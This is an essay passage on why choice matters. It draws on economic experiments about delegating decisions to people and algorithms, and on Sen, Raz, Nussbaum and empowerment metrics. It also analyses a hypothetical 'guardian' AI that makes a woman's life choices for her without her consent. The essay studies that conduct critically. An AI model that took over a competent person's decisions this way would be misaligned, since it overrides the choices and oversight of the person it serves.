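Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made films with an organisation of self-employed women. Datania said in 1992 that when poor women saw videos of other poor women working as health workers, they concluded that they could learn about health too. Before they saw the videos, many of them would probably not have chosen to train as health workers, and a computer might have predicted this correctly. A government that used the prediction to decide what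 courses to offer would have had no reason to offer health training, and the women would have had less chance to discover that they wanted it.

A system that acts on its predictions can also cause a person's preferences to adapt. Suppose Hanna's predictor invites the same four friends to dinner every week because she would have invited them. After ten years she is shy with strangers and wants to see nobody else. The predictions are now more accurate than at the start, partly because she has grown used to the life the predictor arranged. The condition about content was meant to exclude cases like that of Pettit's prisoner, who learned to like his cell. But Hanna meets that condition, since the predictor would introduce her to someone new if she wanted it to, even though it has influenced what she wants.

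Begon's account of control covers this better because it also requires people to form their preferences without coercion, knowing the relevant facts, in a clear state of mind and after careful thought. Hanna's wish to see only her old friends may not meet this condition if she has no idea what other company would be like. But few people's taste in friends would meet it. If we apply it strictly, someone has to judge which of Hanna's wishes are good enough to act on, which is what Sugden feared.

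It is also a mistake to discount every wish that has adapted to a person's circumstances. People with disabilities often rate their lives more highly than healthy people expect, and they usually know more about what living with a disability is like. Suppose Greta said at sixty that she would rather die than live on a ventilator, but most people who have lived on one for a year want to continue. Doctors who follow what she said respect the only view she ever expressed, while doctors who follow what she would probably say after a year rely on a preference that she doesn't have yet and that the treatment would produce. Pettit's account favours her earlier view, since that is the disposition she has now. However, a relative who thinks she was wrong about what life on a ventilator is like has a reason to hesitate, especially if she expressed that view only once.

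## Evidence on how much people value choosing and what it does for them

Greta may want her husband to decide about her treatment even if a computer would reach the same answer, and Hanna may want to decide for herself. Economists have tested whether people care enough about who decides to pay for it, by making the results of deciding and delegating as equal as they can and seeing what people will give up to keep the decision. Psychologists have mostly asked whether people who have choices end up healthier, happier or more motivated than people who don't. These two questions can have different answers. For example, a man may insist on managing his own pension and end up poorer and more worried because he did.

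### Paying to keep a decision

A manager may refuse to delegate only because she expects her deputy to do a worse job. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value the right to decide in a way that excludes this reason. Swiss participants played a game for money in which a *principal* holds the right to run a risky project and can pass it to an *agent*. Each picks a project and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Effort costs points worth money, and only the player who ends up running the project pays for it. The principal also states the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over, without knowing what effort he has chosen.

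Suppose she picks a project that pays her 220 points if it succeeds and 100 if it fails, and chooses an effort of 50, which costs 25 points. Keeping control then gives her an even chance of 195 or 75. She says she would hand over to an agent whose effort is at least 40. At exactly 40, the agent's project gives her a 40% chance of 190 and a 60% chance of 100, and she pays nothing for effort. Because she set the limit herself, she should find delegating at that limit as good as keeping control. Her guess about how hard the agent will work doesn't matter, because she keeps control if the agent's effort is below 40.

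Later in the session, the experimenters show her the two gambles as plain lotteries, without saying that they come from her own decisions. They ask for the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of each one. Suppose she asks for 140 points for the gamble in which she had control and 160 for the one in which she did not. She treated the two as equal in the game, so being in control must have been worth the 20-point difference to her.

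Among the Swiss principals, the difference averaged 27 points, or about 17%. An advantage of the method is that the same person values both gambles, so her attitude to risk affects both. But if she sets the limit too high out of vague caution, the method will overestimate how much she values control.

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately estimated how likely each was to be right. Given those estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions. Participants actually did so in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings. Betting on herself makes a person's own answer count but gives her no more options, which is closer to Hurka's idea of determining what happens than to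 Sen's idea of having alternatives.

The largest premium for choosing comes from the simplest task. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) analysed 50 people, with a mean age of 25, recruited through a London university. Participants picked the better of two shapes, to win £10 on some trials and to avoid losing £10 on others. No rule determined the better shape, so participants were right half the time, and choosing for themselves was worth £5 on average in the trials with winnings. After 120 rounds, they could let an "artificial advisor", which they knew was a computer algorithm, choose for them. They saw its success rate and fee before deciding.

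Half of the advisors were a better bet than guessing, but participants delegated in only 29% of trials. They kept the choice nearly half the time when the advisor was the better bet, and delegated only 5% of the time when it was the worse bet. The average participant did not become as likely to delegate as to choose until the advisor was worth £8.15, a premium of £3.15 over what she could expect from guessing. In the trials with losses, the premium was £4.18. Part of this was overconfidence, since participants thought they picked the right shape 57% of the time. Adjusting for their beliefs about their own accuracy reduces the premiums to £2.50 and £3.53.

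A premium of £3.15 on a choice worth £5 is far larger than any in the quiz or the delegation game. But it describes the offer at which a participant was indifferent between delegating and choosing. Most offers were nowhere near that point, so participants lost about 70p a trial by delegating too little. Some of the premium may also reflect a dislike of fees, or of the arithmetic needed to work out what an advisor with a given success rate and fee is worth, which participants could avoid by guessing. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that participants knew what they were giving up, because their average estimate of how well they had delegated was accurate. But individual estimates matched individual performance only loosely, so many participants probably didn't know how much their guesses were costing them.

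### Deciding for oneself or keeping others out

A principal in the delegation game might keep control because she enjoys carrying out her own decision, dislikes being subject to someone else's, or likes having power over the agent's earnings. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these motives by varying the agent. They ran the game in France and Japan and analysed 274 principals. Some faced a human agent, others faced a computer program that chose its effort at random and acted for no one, and a third group faced the same program acting for a person who only received the money.

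If no other person is involved, the principal can't resent someone's interference or enjoy power over them.

| Who decides if the principal delegates | Possible motives for keeping control | France | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another person | Carrying out one's own decision, power, freedom from interference | 41 | 19 |
| A program acting for another person | Carrying out one's own decision, power | 42 | 31 |
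| A program, with nobody else affected | Carrying out one's own decision | 37 | 41 |

In France the premium hardly depends on whether anyone else is involved. In Japan it is smaller when the alternative is another person, though the evidence for this difference between motives is weak. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that "self-reliance", the wish to implement one's own decision, is the only significant motive in either country. About 89% of the principals had a positive average premium. The sums are small, since 40 points were worth one euro.

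The French result holds in all ten versions of the game. In two, both projects paid both players the same amount, so the principal had no reason to fear that the agent or the program would choose a project that suited it better. However, "self-reliance" is a label for whatever remains after removing other people, which could include other things. Further treatments gave no sign that principals were merely avoiding the program's randomness. But the principal holds the decision at the start of the game, and people often ask more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so this may explain some of the result.

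A different experiment points the other way. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2017) measured what players would pay to carry out their own choice between two alternatives. They found that people wanted to be independent of another person's interference, and that neither power nor freedom of choice explained why they held on to control. Meemann, in *On the economic value of decision rights*, found that people who valued a decision right more tended to prefer self-determination, and that a preference for non-interference also played a part when the decision involved losses. The motives behind the premium therefore seem to depend on the study's design, and perhaps on what is at stake.

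None of this counts for much against Raz's condition of independence. In the laboratory, an anonymous stranger may take over a project only under rules both players have accepted, and only if he meets a standard the principal has set. A woman who doesn't mind this might still mind her husband opening her letters. The treatments with programs do suggest that people would still lose something of value by losing control to a machine, even if elsewhere in their lives they care only about interference by humans.

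Some people would rather not choose, which averages don't show. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva found that some people choosing between two gambles preferred to let a coin decide, even when they had to pay for it.

### When the decision would go to an AI

The programs in these experiments were crude, and the people reluctant to use them might have been more willing to delegate to a system that clearly performs well. *Delegating in the Age of AI*, by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, tested this in two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. They measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the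 AI than to the human.

Japanese principals showed the reverse pattern, giving up the most to keep a decision from a program. One likely reason is that the program in the delegation game chose its effort at random, whereas the agents for hiring and forecasting performed well. If so, people's distrust of machines depends on the machine, while their reluctance to hand over decisions is more general.

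The value people place on choosing for themselves isn't constant. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), a set of three experiments with 841 participants, compared algorithms with human decision-makers in financial and romantic matters, and varied how much say participants kept and how much they stood to gain. Participants showed little general dislike of algorithms. They cared about both how much say they had and how much they could gain, but weighed them differently in the two settings.

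People are also more willing to delegate a decision when they can take it back. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let participants competing as sellers hand their pricing to a self-learning algorithm. Between 45% and 86% did so, and significantly more did when they could override its prices. This seems to fit a preference for Hanna's delegate AI over her guardian, but it doesn't show that people value choosing for its own sake, because a seller who cares only about profit would also want to be able to correct bad prices.

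Other recent work is less informative about the premium than it first appears. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain over coloured chips in groups of three, with help from a language model. The model was an advisor in one game, making suggestions that a player could accept or change. In another it was a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and in a third it was a delegate that made offers or replies the player could not veto. When asked which they would use again, 44% of players chose the advisor, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none of them. Groups with the delegate did better than groups in an earlier experiment without AI, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.10).

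The instructions deliberately didn't mention that the model bargained better than people do, so the players weren't knowingly giving up money. Their preference didn't cost them anything either. Each player had only 60 seconds to make a proposal, and waiting for the model took about 10 of them, so some who ignored its advice may just have been short of time.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) instead reports what people would pay for an AI to take over tasks. The median was $8.99 a month for support at work, $5 for personal finance and $2 for mental health and emotional support. People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but among those who would pay, trust didn't significantly affect the amount. These are prices for a service that saves time, so a low figure may reflect attachment to the task, doubt about the service, or free alternatives.

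People therefore remain reluctant to delegate when the other decider is an AI, though in some settings less so than when it is a person. It is less certain whether the premium persists in the strict sense, with equal results and a measured price. The best evidence on this still comes from studies using algorithms that picked shapes in 2017 and programs that chose their effort at random in 2020. Neither the algorithms nor the programs had any information about the person they were acting for, and such information would be the main advantage of Hanna's predictor.

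### Whether people with choices do better

The best-known study of what choice does for people took place in a Connecticut nursing home. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin described it in *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976). The home's administrator told the 47 residents of one floor that they were responsible for themselves and could decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time. He let each of them choose a plant to look after and pick which of two evenings to see a film. He told the 44 residents of another floor that the staff were responsible for their happiness. These residents received plants that the nurses would water, and the staff chose their film evening.

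Three weeks later, nurses who didn't know the purpose of the study rated 93% of the first group as improved overall and 71% of the comparison group as more debilitated. In a 1977 follow-up, *Long-Term Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention with the Institutionalized Aged*, Rodin and Langer reported that after eighteen months 7 of the 47 residents with more responsibility had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 others (30%).

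Many later writers cite the deaths, but few mention the journal's 1978 correction, which reported that Rodin and Langer had miscalculated their test and that the difference in mortality was only marginally significant. A standard test on these counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.09, which means that a gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in eleven if the programme had no effect. Langer and Rodin also allocated whole floors rather than individuals, so one floor's better nurses or friendlier residents could account for some of the gap. The programme combined choices with a speech about responsibility and a plant that needed care.

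Richard Schulz reported a cleaner experiment in the same year, in *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged*. Students visited residents of a retirement home. Some residents decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted, some only knew in advance when a visitor would come, some had visitors at random, and some had none. Residents who controlled the visits did better than those with random visits or no visits, but no better than those who only knew when to expect someone. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa returned in 1978, the residents who had benefited had declined steeply after the visits ended, while the others had stayed much the same. On this evidence, residents benefited from having something to look forward to rather than from control itself, and a guardian AI could provide that by planning events and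 telling people about them in advance.

Choice had a modest benefit in experiments with larger samples and less serious outcomes. Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson pooled 41 studies in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (2008). Intrinsic motivation means wanting to do a task for its own sake, and researchers often measure it by whether people continue the task in their free time. Offering a choice raised it by about 0.3 standard deviations, so the average person with a choice was more motivated than roughly 62% of people without one. Choice also improved effort, performance and people's sense of their own competence.

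Some of these studies used *yoked* comparisons, in which a researcher gives each person without a choice exactly what someone with a choice picked. If Maya chooses a puzzle about animals, Joel gets the same puzzle. Both then do the same thing, which is nearly what the case of Hanna requires. Patall and colleagues found a larger benefit of choice in such studies. But Joel's puzzle may suit him less because Maya picked it, so yoking does not control for how well the activity suits each person.

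Another of their findings is hard to reconcile with any of the philosophical accounts. Trivial choices, such as the colour of a pen, raised motivation more than choices between activities, whereas Raz's and Sen's accounts would lead us to expect the largest effect from choices among good and different alternatives. Perhaps small choices make people feel in charge without requiring a decision they could get wrong. That is useful to a teacher, but it suggests that the experiments measure a feeling that can be produced without giving people any choice that matters.

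The effect also depends on who makes the choice when people don't make it themselves. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave anagrams to Anglo American and Asian American children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. Some children chose the category of anagram, some were given one chosen by the experimenter, and some were told their mothers had chosen it. The Anglo American children solved the most anagrams and kept at them longest in their free time when they had chosen for themselves. The Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen. In a second study with a mathematics game, Asian American children were more motivated when their classmates had chosen details such as the name of their spaceship than when they had chosen these themselves.

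These results are evidence against the claim that choosing for oneself motivates everyone. They don't show that Asian American children will be less interested in running their own lives as adults, or that they would welcome a decision by just anyone, since a choice by strangers did not help them. A child who does the puzzle her mother picked may do it with her mother in mind, and an AI's choice of the same puzzle might mean nothing to her.

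More options aren't always better, as Dworkin argued. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman pooled 99 comparisons of larger with smaller assortments, covering 7,202 participants, in *Choice Overload* (2015). Larger assortments made people less satisfied and less likely to buy when the options were complex, the task was hard, or people didn't know what they wanted. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues had pooled 50 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect close to zero, probably because they combined situations where more options help with situations where they hurt. In nearly all of these experiments, even the smaller assortment offered a choice, so they are evidence about the effect of adding a fiftieth pension plan, but not much evidence about the effect of having only one.

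In the World Values Survey, interviewers ask people in many countries to rate, from 1 to 10, how much free choice and control they feel they have over how their lives turn out. In *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (2008), Ronald Inglehart, Roberto Foa and colleagues reported that happiness rose between 1981 and 2007 in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data. They attributed much of the rise to a growing sense of free choice, measured by this rating. Paolo Verme analysed more than 260,000 answers from over 80 countries in *Happiness, Freedom and Control* (2009) and found that the rating predicted life satisfaction better than health, income, employment or marriage did.

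The size of these samples doesn't fix a basic weakness. The same person gives both ratings in the same interview, so a cheerful temperament or a good week raises both, and someone who is satisfied may feel in control because things are going her way. Feeling in control is also different from having options. Agnes, who loves the convent she can't leave, might rate her control at nine, while someone with a hundred careers open to her and a demanding boss might say four. Hanna could give a high rating under any of the four arrangements, and might give her highest under the predictor, which never thwarts her.

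### What such evidence can establish

Improvements in health, mood or motivation, however large, can't support the claim that choice has value beyond its results. If the nursing-home programme did keep residents alive longer, that is an excellent reason to offer such programmes, but an instrumental one. Someone who thinks choice matters only for its results can accept everything that Patall and colleagues found, and add that a guardian AI which produced the same motivation by other means would do just as well.

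When people accept worse results to keep control, they show that they value deciding, but people can value things that do them no good, as when a collector overpays for a worthless stamp. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the taste for choice may be a rule of thumb. Things we pick for ourselves usually suit us better, and we learn more from what we bring about, so we may have come to enjoy picking even when it gains us nothing, as with meaningless shapes.

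Such an explanation doesn't refute the philosophical claim, just as an evolutionary account of why people love their children doesn't show that the love is a mistake. But the explanation does give us more reason to distrust the feeling that Jill loses something without her other options. The premium is better evidence against the opposite view, that people care about choice only when they expect it to bring better results. Sen asked only whether it is absurd to see a loss when unchosen options disappear, and many people evidently don't think it is.

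Judgements about other people avoid part of the difficulty. In *Freedom counts*, participants compared option sets as spectators, and an overwhelming majority gave freedom intrinsic value. Spectators don't get the pleasure of choosing, so that pleasure can't explain their answers, though they may still suspect that the other person will find some use for a larger set. Participants agreed much more about how much freedom the sets offered than about how the sets compared for people's welfare, as we would expect if many of them thought of freedom as something people are owed.

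### The experiment that would come closest

A better test would hold fixed everything except who decides. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) provides a starting point. In that experiment, 296 people chose between pairs of lotteries, and AI agents then predicted their choices in new pairs. One kind of agent worked from a person's earlier choices, and another from instructions she had written. Real payments depended on the answers. Each person decided which kind of agent should act for her, but she did not have to put a price on choosing for herself.

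People don't always make the same choice when they see the same pair of lotteries twice, so a researcher could tune each agent to match a participant's choices about as often as the participant repeats them. She would tell participants this, then ask what they would pay to choose for themselves. If they paid, it couldn't be for results that suited them better. They might still be paying for the enjoyment of choosing, so the researcher should also let them make a choice that has no effect, and see how much more they would pay for one that does.

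A separate test would measure how much people value having alternatives they would not choose. Suppose a diner says that she wants the lentil soup, and the waiter at once offers her a small discount to accept a menu with only the soup on it. She will eat the soup either way and has no time to change her mind, so the smallest discount she would accept measures how much she values having the other dishes available. Neri and Rommeswinkel came closest to this test when they compared players who chose between two alternatives with players who had only one. They found no sign that players valued freedom of choice. This is some evidence against Sen, but it is weak because the alternatives were abstract payoffs, and choosing between payoffs cannot be an act of fasting or forgiving.

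Both tests should therefore compare decisions that people care about, such as which course to take or how to spend a free month, with decisions they don't care about. The researcher could also explain the rule-of-thumb theory to participants and let them revise their answers. If a premium remained after that, it would be something like the considered evaluation that Sen thinks others should respect.

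No such experiment can test the guardian AI. In all the games above, the participant herself decides whether to delegate, so the games measure how much people value the difference between Hanna's adviser and her delegate. A guardian also takes away the decision whether to delegate. Ethics committees require participants to agree to an experiment and to be free to leave it, so anyone a researcher placed under a guardian could withdraw her permission, which means the guardian would really be a delegate.

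## When an AI secures a good life and makes the choices

No experiment can place Hanna under a real guardian AI, so we have to use the four accounts of why choice matters to work out what she would lose. The table uses the adviser AI, which leaves every decision to her, as the baseline. Her elementary functionings, her moods, her skills and other people's opinion of her are the same in every column.

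| View | Guardian | Predictor | Delegate | Adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing is part of well-being | Worse off, more in some areas of life than in others | Worse off if choosing has to be her own act, otherwise no loss | Little or no loss | No loss |
| A good life is self-directed | Much worse off | Worse off | No loss while she goes on directing the arrangement | No loss unless it manipulates her |
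| People are owed choice | Wronged; silent on whether she is worse off | Wronged; silent on whether she is worse off | Not wronged | Not wronged unless it manipulates her |
| Only results matter | No loss | No loss | No loss | No loss |

On Sen's view, Hanna's loss under the guardian is large for her friendships and negligible for her blood pressure. The loss for her work falls in between, since she can no longer take pride in having turned down dull commissions. We therefore have to judge the loss separately for each part of her life, and we would need weights to combine these judgments into a total.

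Raz and Wall would look at Hanna's whole life and find that she isn't directing it, which makes it worse. But we can't tell from Wall's argument whether anyone has wronged her. Nussbaum and Scanlon can say that the guardian has wronged her, but not whether her life has gone worse.

The predictor is a harder case for Sen, because it gives Hanna effective power over her life but no control. If effective power is enough to make other lives count as open to her, her refined functionings are the same as under the adviser, and she lacks only the separate activity of choosing. On the self-direction view, effective power isn't enough, because Hanna's values shape her life without her making the choices. The predictor also wrongs her, since a competent adult can reasonably object to a system that guesses what she would choose when it could have asked her.

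Hanna has chosen to let the delegate decide for her, and her alternatives stay open because she can withdraw her permission. Small losses are still possible. For example, if the delegate picks a birthday present for her sister, the present loses what Scanlon calls its representative value.

The bottom row is uniform only because we assumed equal results, which a real guardian might not deliver.

### What changes the verdicts

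Suppose a guardian AI controls only Hanna's heating. On Raz's view, she loses almost nothing, because she still has an adequate range of options for directing her life. On Scanlon's view, she has little to complain about, since most people have no strong reason to want a say in when a boiler switches on. If the guardian instead controls only whom she sees, something is seriously wrong on all three views that value choice for more than its results. So the loss depends on how important the controlled areas are as well as how many there are, and it may grow faster than their number. A person who decides nothing about her work can still shape her life through her friends and her evenings, but she can do less of this with each area she loses.

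Being able to take the choice back matters on every view, though for different reasons. For someone who cares about results, it protects against the delegate choosing badly. For Raz, it keeps Hanna in charge. But her right to dismiss the delegate matters only as far as she can use it. After ten years, the delegate may hold her customers' details, her medical history and her arrangements with suppliers, and dismissing it could take her months of work. London and Heidari (2023) point out in *Beneficent Intelligence* that relying on an AI for tasks critical to a person's plans makes her vulnerable to its faults, even if the tasks were routine when she did them herself.

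Hanna also has to be able to judge the arrangement. If the delegate reports on its own performance and is her only source of information about her accounts, her satisfaction with it is weak evidence that it serves her well. A yearly check by her sister or an accountant would help. It is harder to check whether she would have enjoyed another life more, because she never sees that life and nobody can report on it.

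The verdicts also depend on how badly Hanna would choose by herself. Let *g* be how much better her life would go if the guardian decided, leaving aside any value in choosing, and let *k* be the value to her of deciding for herself. If choice is one part of well-being among others, she is better off under the guardian whenever *g* is larger than *k*. If only results matter, *k* is zero and any gain is enough. Ida's choice between two towns raised the same problem of how to determine *k*. A larger *g* doesn't remove the complaint that the guardian has treated Hanna as incompetent, although a grave risk that people commonly misjudge may weaken it.

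Comparing the guardian with no help at all can make us overestimate *g*. Suppose Hanna, left to herself, forgets half her blood pressure tablets. A guardian that makes sure she takes them does her a lot of good, but an adviser that reminds her might get her to take nearly all of them. The guardian then does better than the adviser only on days when she hears the reminder and still doesn't take the tablet, and on some of those days she may have a reason, such as a side effect the AI doesn't know about.

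If Hanna were six years old, the guardian would be the best of the four. The adviser would leave her to make decisions she couldn't yet make, and the predictor would give her what a six-year-old would choose. The guardian's task would be to prepare her to do without it, so a guardian that kept her healthy and happy but never let her practise deciding would fail her.

Now suppose Hanna is eighty and has dementia. The predictor has an advantage over the guardian, because it can follow values she formed while she was well. But if she always disliked company and now loves the singing group at her care home, it has to follow either her earlier preference or her present one. She may also have lost only some of her abilities. If she cannot manage money but can say whom she wants to see, she should still decide about visitors. The delegate depends on her permission, so once she can no longer review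 or withdraw it, the delegate becomes a predictor or a guardian, even though its software has not changed.

### Choosing not to choose

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends delegation in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015). People often leave a decision to a doctor, a spouse or a default rule because they are busy, know little about the matter, or don't want to be responsible for the result. Sunstein argues that they exercise their freedom when they delegate. Making them decide for themselves because it would supposedly be good for them overrides a choice they have already made and may be paternalistic.

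He seems right about the moment of delegation. If Hanna, at fifty-two, compares life with and without the delegate and hands over her diary and her commissions, she has made an important decision. But she makes it in an afternoon, and the arrangement may last thirty years.

It is more plausible that Hanna goes on choosing the delegate as long as she leaves it in place when she could stop it than that her original decision covers everything that follows. If the original decision were enough, the wife in Mill's example, who freely enters a marriage that leaves her with no say, would be directing her life for as long as the marriage lasted. The view that Hanna goes on choosing is convincing if she thinks about the arrangement now and then, like Pettit's woman who reads the accounts of her flat each month, but much less so if she has forgotten that she could run her own diary or is too frightened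 to try.

If Hanna forgets that she can end the arrangement, that doesn't necessarily mean someone has wronged her, any more than Scanlon's gym wrongs the member who forgets his shoes. A company that reminds her every year and makes ending the arrangement easy has probably done what it owes her. But if she deletes the reminder unread, she isn't exercising much choice, and on the self-direction view her life is going worse in this respect than it did when she was fifty-two.

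The company could require her to renew her permission every year. That might make her think, or she might click through the request, as people do with cookie notices. She would learn more by taking back one area of her life for a month, because she could compare her own decisions with the delegate's. She would also keep up her skills, but the month might go badly.

London and Heidari describe restrictions that people can reasonably impose on themselves. Someone who sends embarrassing messages when drunk might install software that blocks them, and an older person who fears scams might let an AI cut off suspicious calls. They think such systems are permissible because the person sets them up herself to guard against behaviour she can foresee, and because the restrictions are "limited in both duration and extent". A delegate that runs Hanna's whole life indefinitely has neither limit.

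The limit on extent seems more important. People make many good commitments for life, such as having children, but a parent still has decisions to make every day. Hanna loses nothing that matters if she lets the delegate choose her electricity tariff until she dies. But if it chooses her friends for just two years, she may end up with friends she would never have picked and no others to return to.

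### London and Heidari's model of assistance

London and Heidari turn ideas from Sen and Nussbaum into a formal test of when an AI system benefits someone. They build on the mathematical version of Sen's theory that Schokkaert also sets out, adding terms for the person's own characteristics, such as eyesight or the ability to read, and for the conditions of her society. An interaction with an AI can change her capability set, *Q*, by changing her resources, characteristics or society.

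They pick out two parts of *Q*. The first, *Q*\*, contains the lives in which she reaches a minimum level of each of Nussbaum's central capabilities, and everyone is entitled to have at least one such life available. The second, *M*, contains the lives that are best by her own considered values. Because these values may have several dimensions, a life belongs to *M* if no other available life is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one.

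London and Heidari then state two conditions that any permissible interaction has to meet. It must not empty *Q*\*, and for every life that was in *M*, a life at least as good on every dimension must still be available. An interaction can meet both conditions and still be wrong.

Suppose Hanna cares about craft and company, and rates the lives open to her as follows.

| Life | Craft | Company |
| --- | --- | --- |
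| Bookbinding | 8 | 5 |
| Teaching | 6 | 8 |
| Shop work | 5 | 4 |

Bookbinding and teaching are both in *M*, because each beats the other on one dimension. Shop work is worse than either on each dimension. An AI could make shop work unavailable and still meet the second condition, since she would keep her two best lives, but making teaching unavailable would break it, because none of the remaining lives scores 8 for company. This fits Raz's objection to guardians who rank good lives that have no ranking.

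Now suppose the guardian finds Hanna a post teaching bookbinding, worth 8 on both dimensions, and closes off everything else. The new life is at least as good as each of her old ones on both dimensions, so the second condition is met. The guardian's action also satisfies London and Heidari's definition of assistance that advances a person's life plans, which requires only that nothing in *M* gets worse and something gets better. Closing off her other lives therefore doesn't count as a loss in the model, which is the feature Sen questioned in elementary evaluation.

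The model still allows other objections to the guardian. Nussbaum's list includes practical reason and control over one's environment. If a life in which the guardian makes every decision falls below the minimum for either, *Q*\* is empty and the first condition fails. Or Hanna might care about deciding for herself, which would add a third dimension on which the life the guardian provides scores badly. The first objection rests on a list of what everyone is entitled to and the second on Hanna's own values, so neither relies on the idea that alternatives are good in themselves.

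London and Heidari also discuss paternalism. In an example they adapt, a traveller says goodbye to his friend on a subway platform and steps onto the wrong train, and the friend pulls him off. The friend's action is justified because it meets four requirements: he knows what the traveller would choose on reflection, the traveller doesn't know an important fact, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled off a train is a small burden compared with going the wrong way.

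Hanna's guardian fails this test, because it acts on its own view of her good and has plenty of time to tell her what it knows. The predictor knows what she would choose, as the test requires. But it too could tell her or ask her, so it is no more justified than someone who grabs a friend's arm instead of saying that the train is going downtown. London and Heidari add that justified paternalism is probably rare, partly because people often misjudge one another's values.

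They are equally strict about what counts as a benefit. On their account, adding options isn't enough to count as meaningful assistance. A voice-controlled speaker that lets someone play music without picking up her phone adds to *Q*, but they call this only a weak benefit because for most people it does nothing for the life they want to lead. For an older person who is starting to forget what she has bought, an AI that plans meals and keeps track of the shopping could help preserve her independence.

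The model describes competent adults at the time they deal with an AI and treats their values as fixed, so it can't represent Hanna's change between fifty-two and eighty, or a predictor that slowly narrows her tastes. London and Heidari offer it as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. They don't intend developers to program it into a system that checks itself, which would require the system to know Hanna's considered values.

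### Assistants that maximise a person's empowerment

Other researchers have tried to avoid having to know a person's values. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which is roughly the influence that an agent's actions have on later states of the world. They defined it as the channel capacity between actions and later states, meaning the most information that the actions can carry about those states. If Hanna can reliably bring about any one of four different outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the same thing happens whatever she does, it is 0.

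Yuqing Du and colleagues used empowerment as a goal for assistants in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). An assistant that tries to infer what a person wants may guess wrong and work against her. One that maximises her empowerment tries to leave her able to do many things, whatever she wants. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues developed the idea into a method that scales to more complex settings.

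*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants based on language models. The assistant completes the longest stretch of text to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, then stops. If a programmer has written the start of a routine function, the assistant finishes it. When several continuations are plausible, it leaves the decision to her. The reasoning is that typing predictable text gives her little influence over the result, so she loses little when the assistant types it.

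Dividing the work between a predictor and an adviser in this way is promising, at least for code. But in other areas, a predictable action can still matter a great deal. Hanna has rung her sister on her birthday every year for thirty years, and any competent system could predict that she will ring again. If it made the call in her voice, or wrote the message she always writes, it would take over one of the few things that week that had to come from her.

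Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) is the most developed recent work on measuring people's power. They take inspiration from Sen and argue that channel capacity has no clear connection to reaching goals. Their measure starts from a person's capability to attain each possible goal, *C*, which is the probability that she would reach the goal if she had it, discounted for delay. Her power is then log₂ Σ *C*^ζ, summed over all her possible goals, where ζ is a number above 1 that gives extra weight to goals she can reach reliably. They suggest ζ = 2.

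If she is certain to reach whichever of two goals she wants, her power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she has a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four goals she wants, it is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The measure therefore ranks two sure options above four doubtful ones, which is an advantage over simply counting options. It also gives an assistant a reason not to overwhelm people. Heitzig and Potham derive the best size for a menu when a person sometimes picks the wrong item. If β measures how accurately she chooses, the best size is about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options. The measure still strongly favors variety, since she would get the option she wanted only about 53% of the time on that menu, compared with 83% on a menu of five.

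The measure also leaves out how good the options are, because Heitzig and Potham assume that power depends only on how attainable each goal is. If Hanna can have any of forty breakfast cereals, her power is log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. If she can become a teacher or a bookbinder but has to eat porridge, it is 1 bit. They leave out the value of goals because an AI that had to judge it would need a deep understanding of human life, and they cite the difficulty of compiling a list of fundamental capabilities as an objection to London and Heidari's approach. They note that the sum could weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it. Cereals would then count for less if few people cared which one they ate, but the system would again have to guess what she wants.

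The measure also doesn't depend on who makes the choice. Heitzig and Potham require a person's capability to depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events. Suppose that Hanna would talk about teaching if she wanted to teach, and the predictor would hear this and find her a post. Her capability to become a teacher is then the same as if she had applied for the post herself. Under the guardian, only one life is possible, so her power is 0 bits. The measure therefore separates the guardian from the predictor, the delegate and the adviser, but it can't separate those three from one another. It measures something close to Sen's effective power.

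An AI that maximised this kind of power would behave well in some ways. It would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, because people make mistakes. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the AI waits for her to confirm it once before acting. The AI would also make binding commitments about its behaviour, so that people could plan around it.

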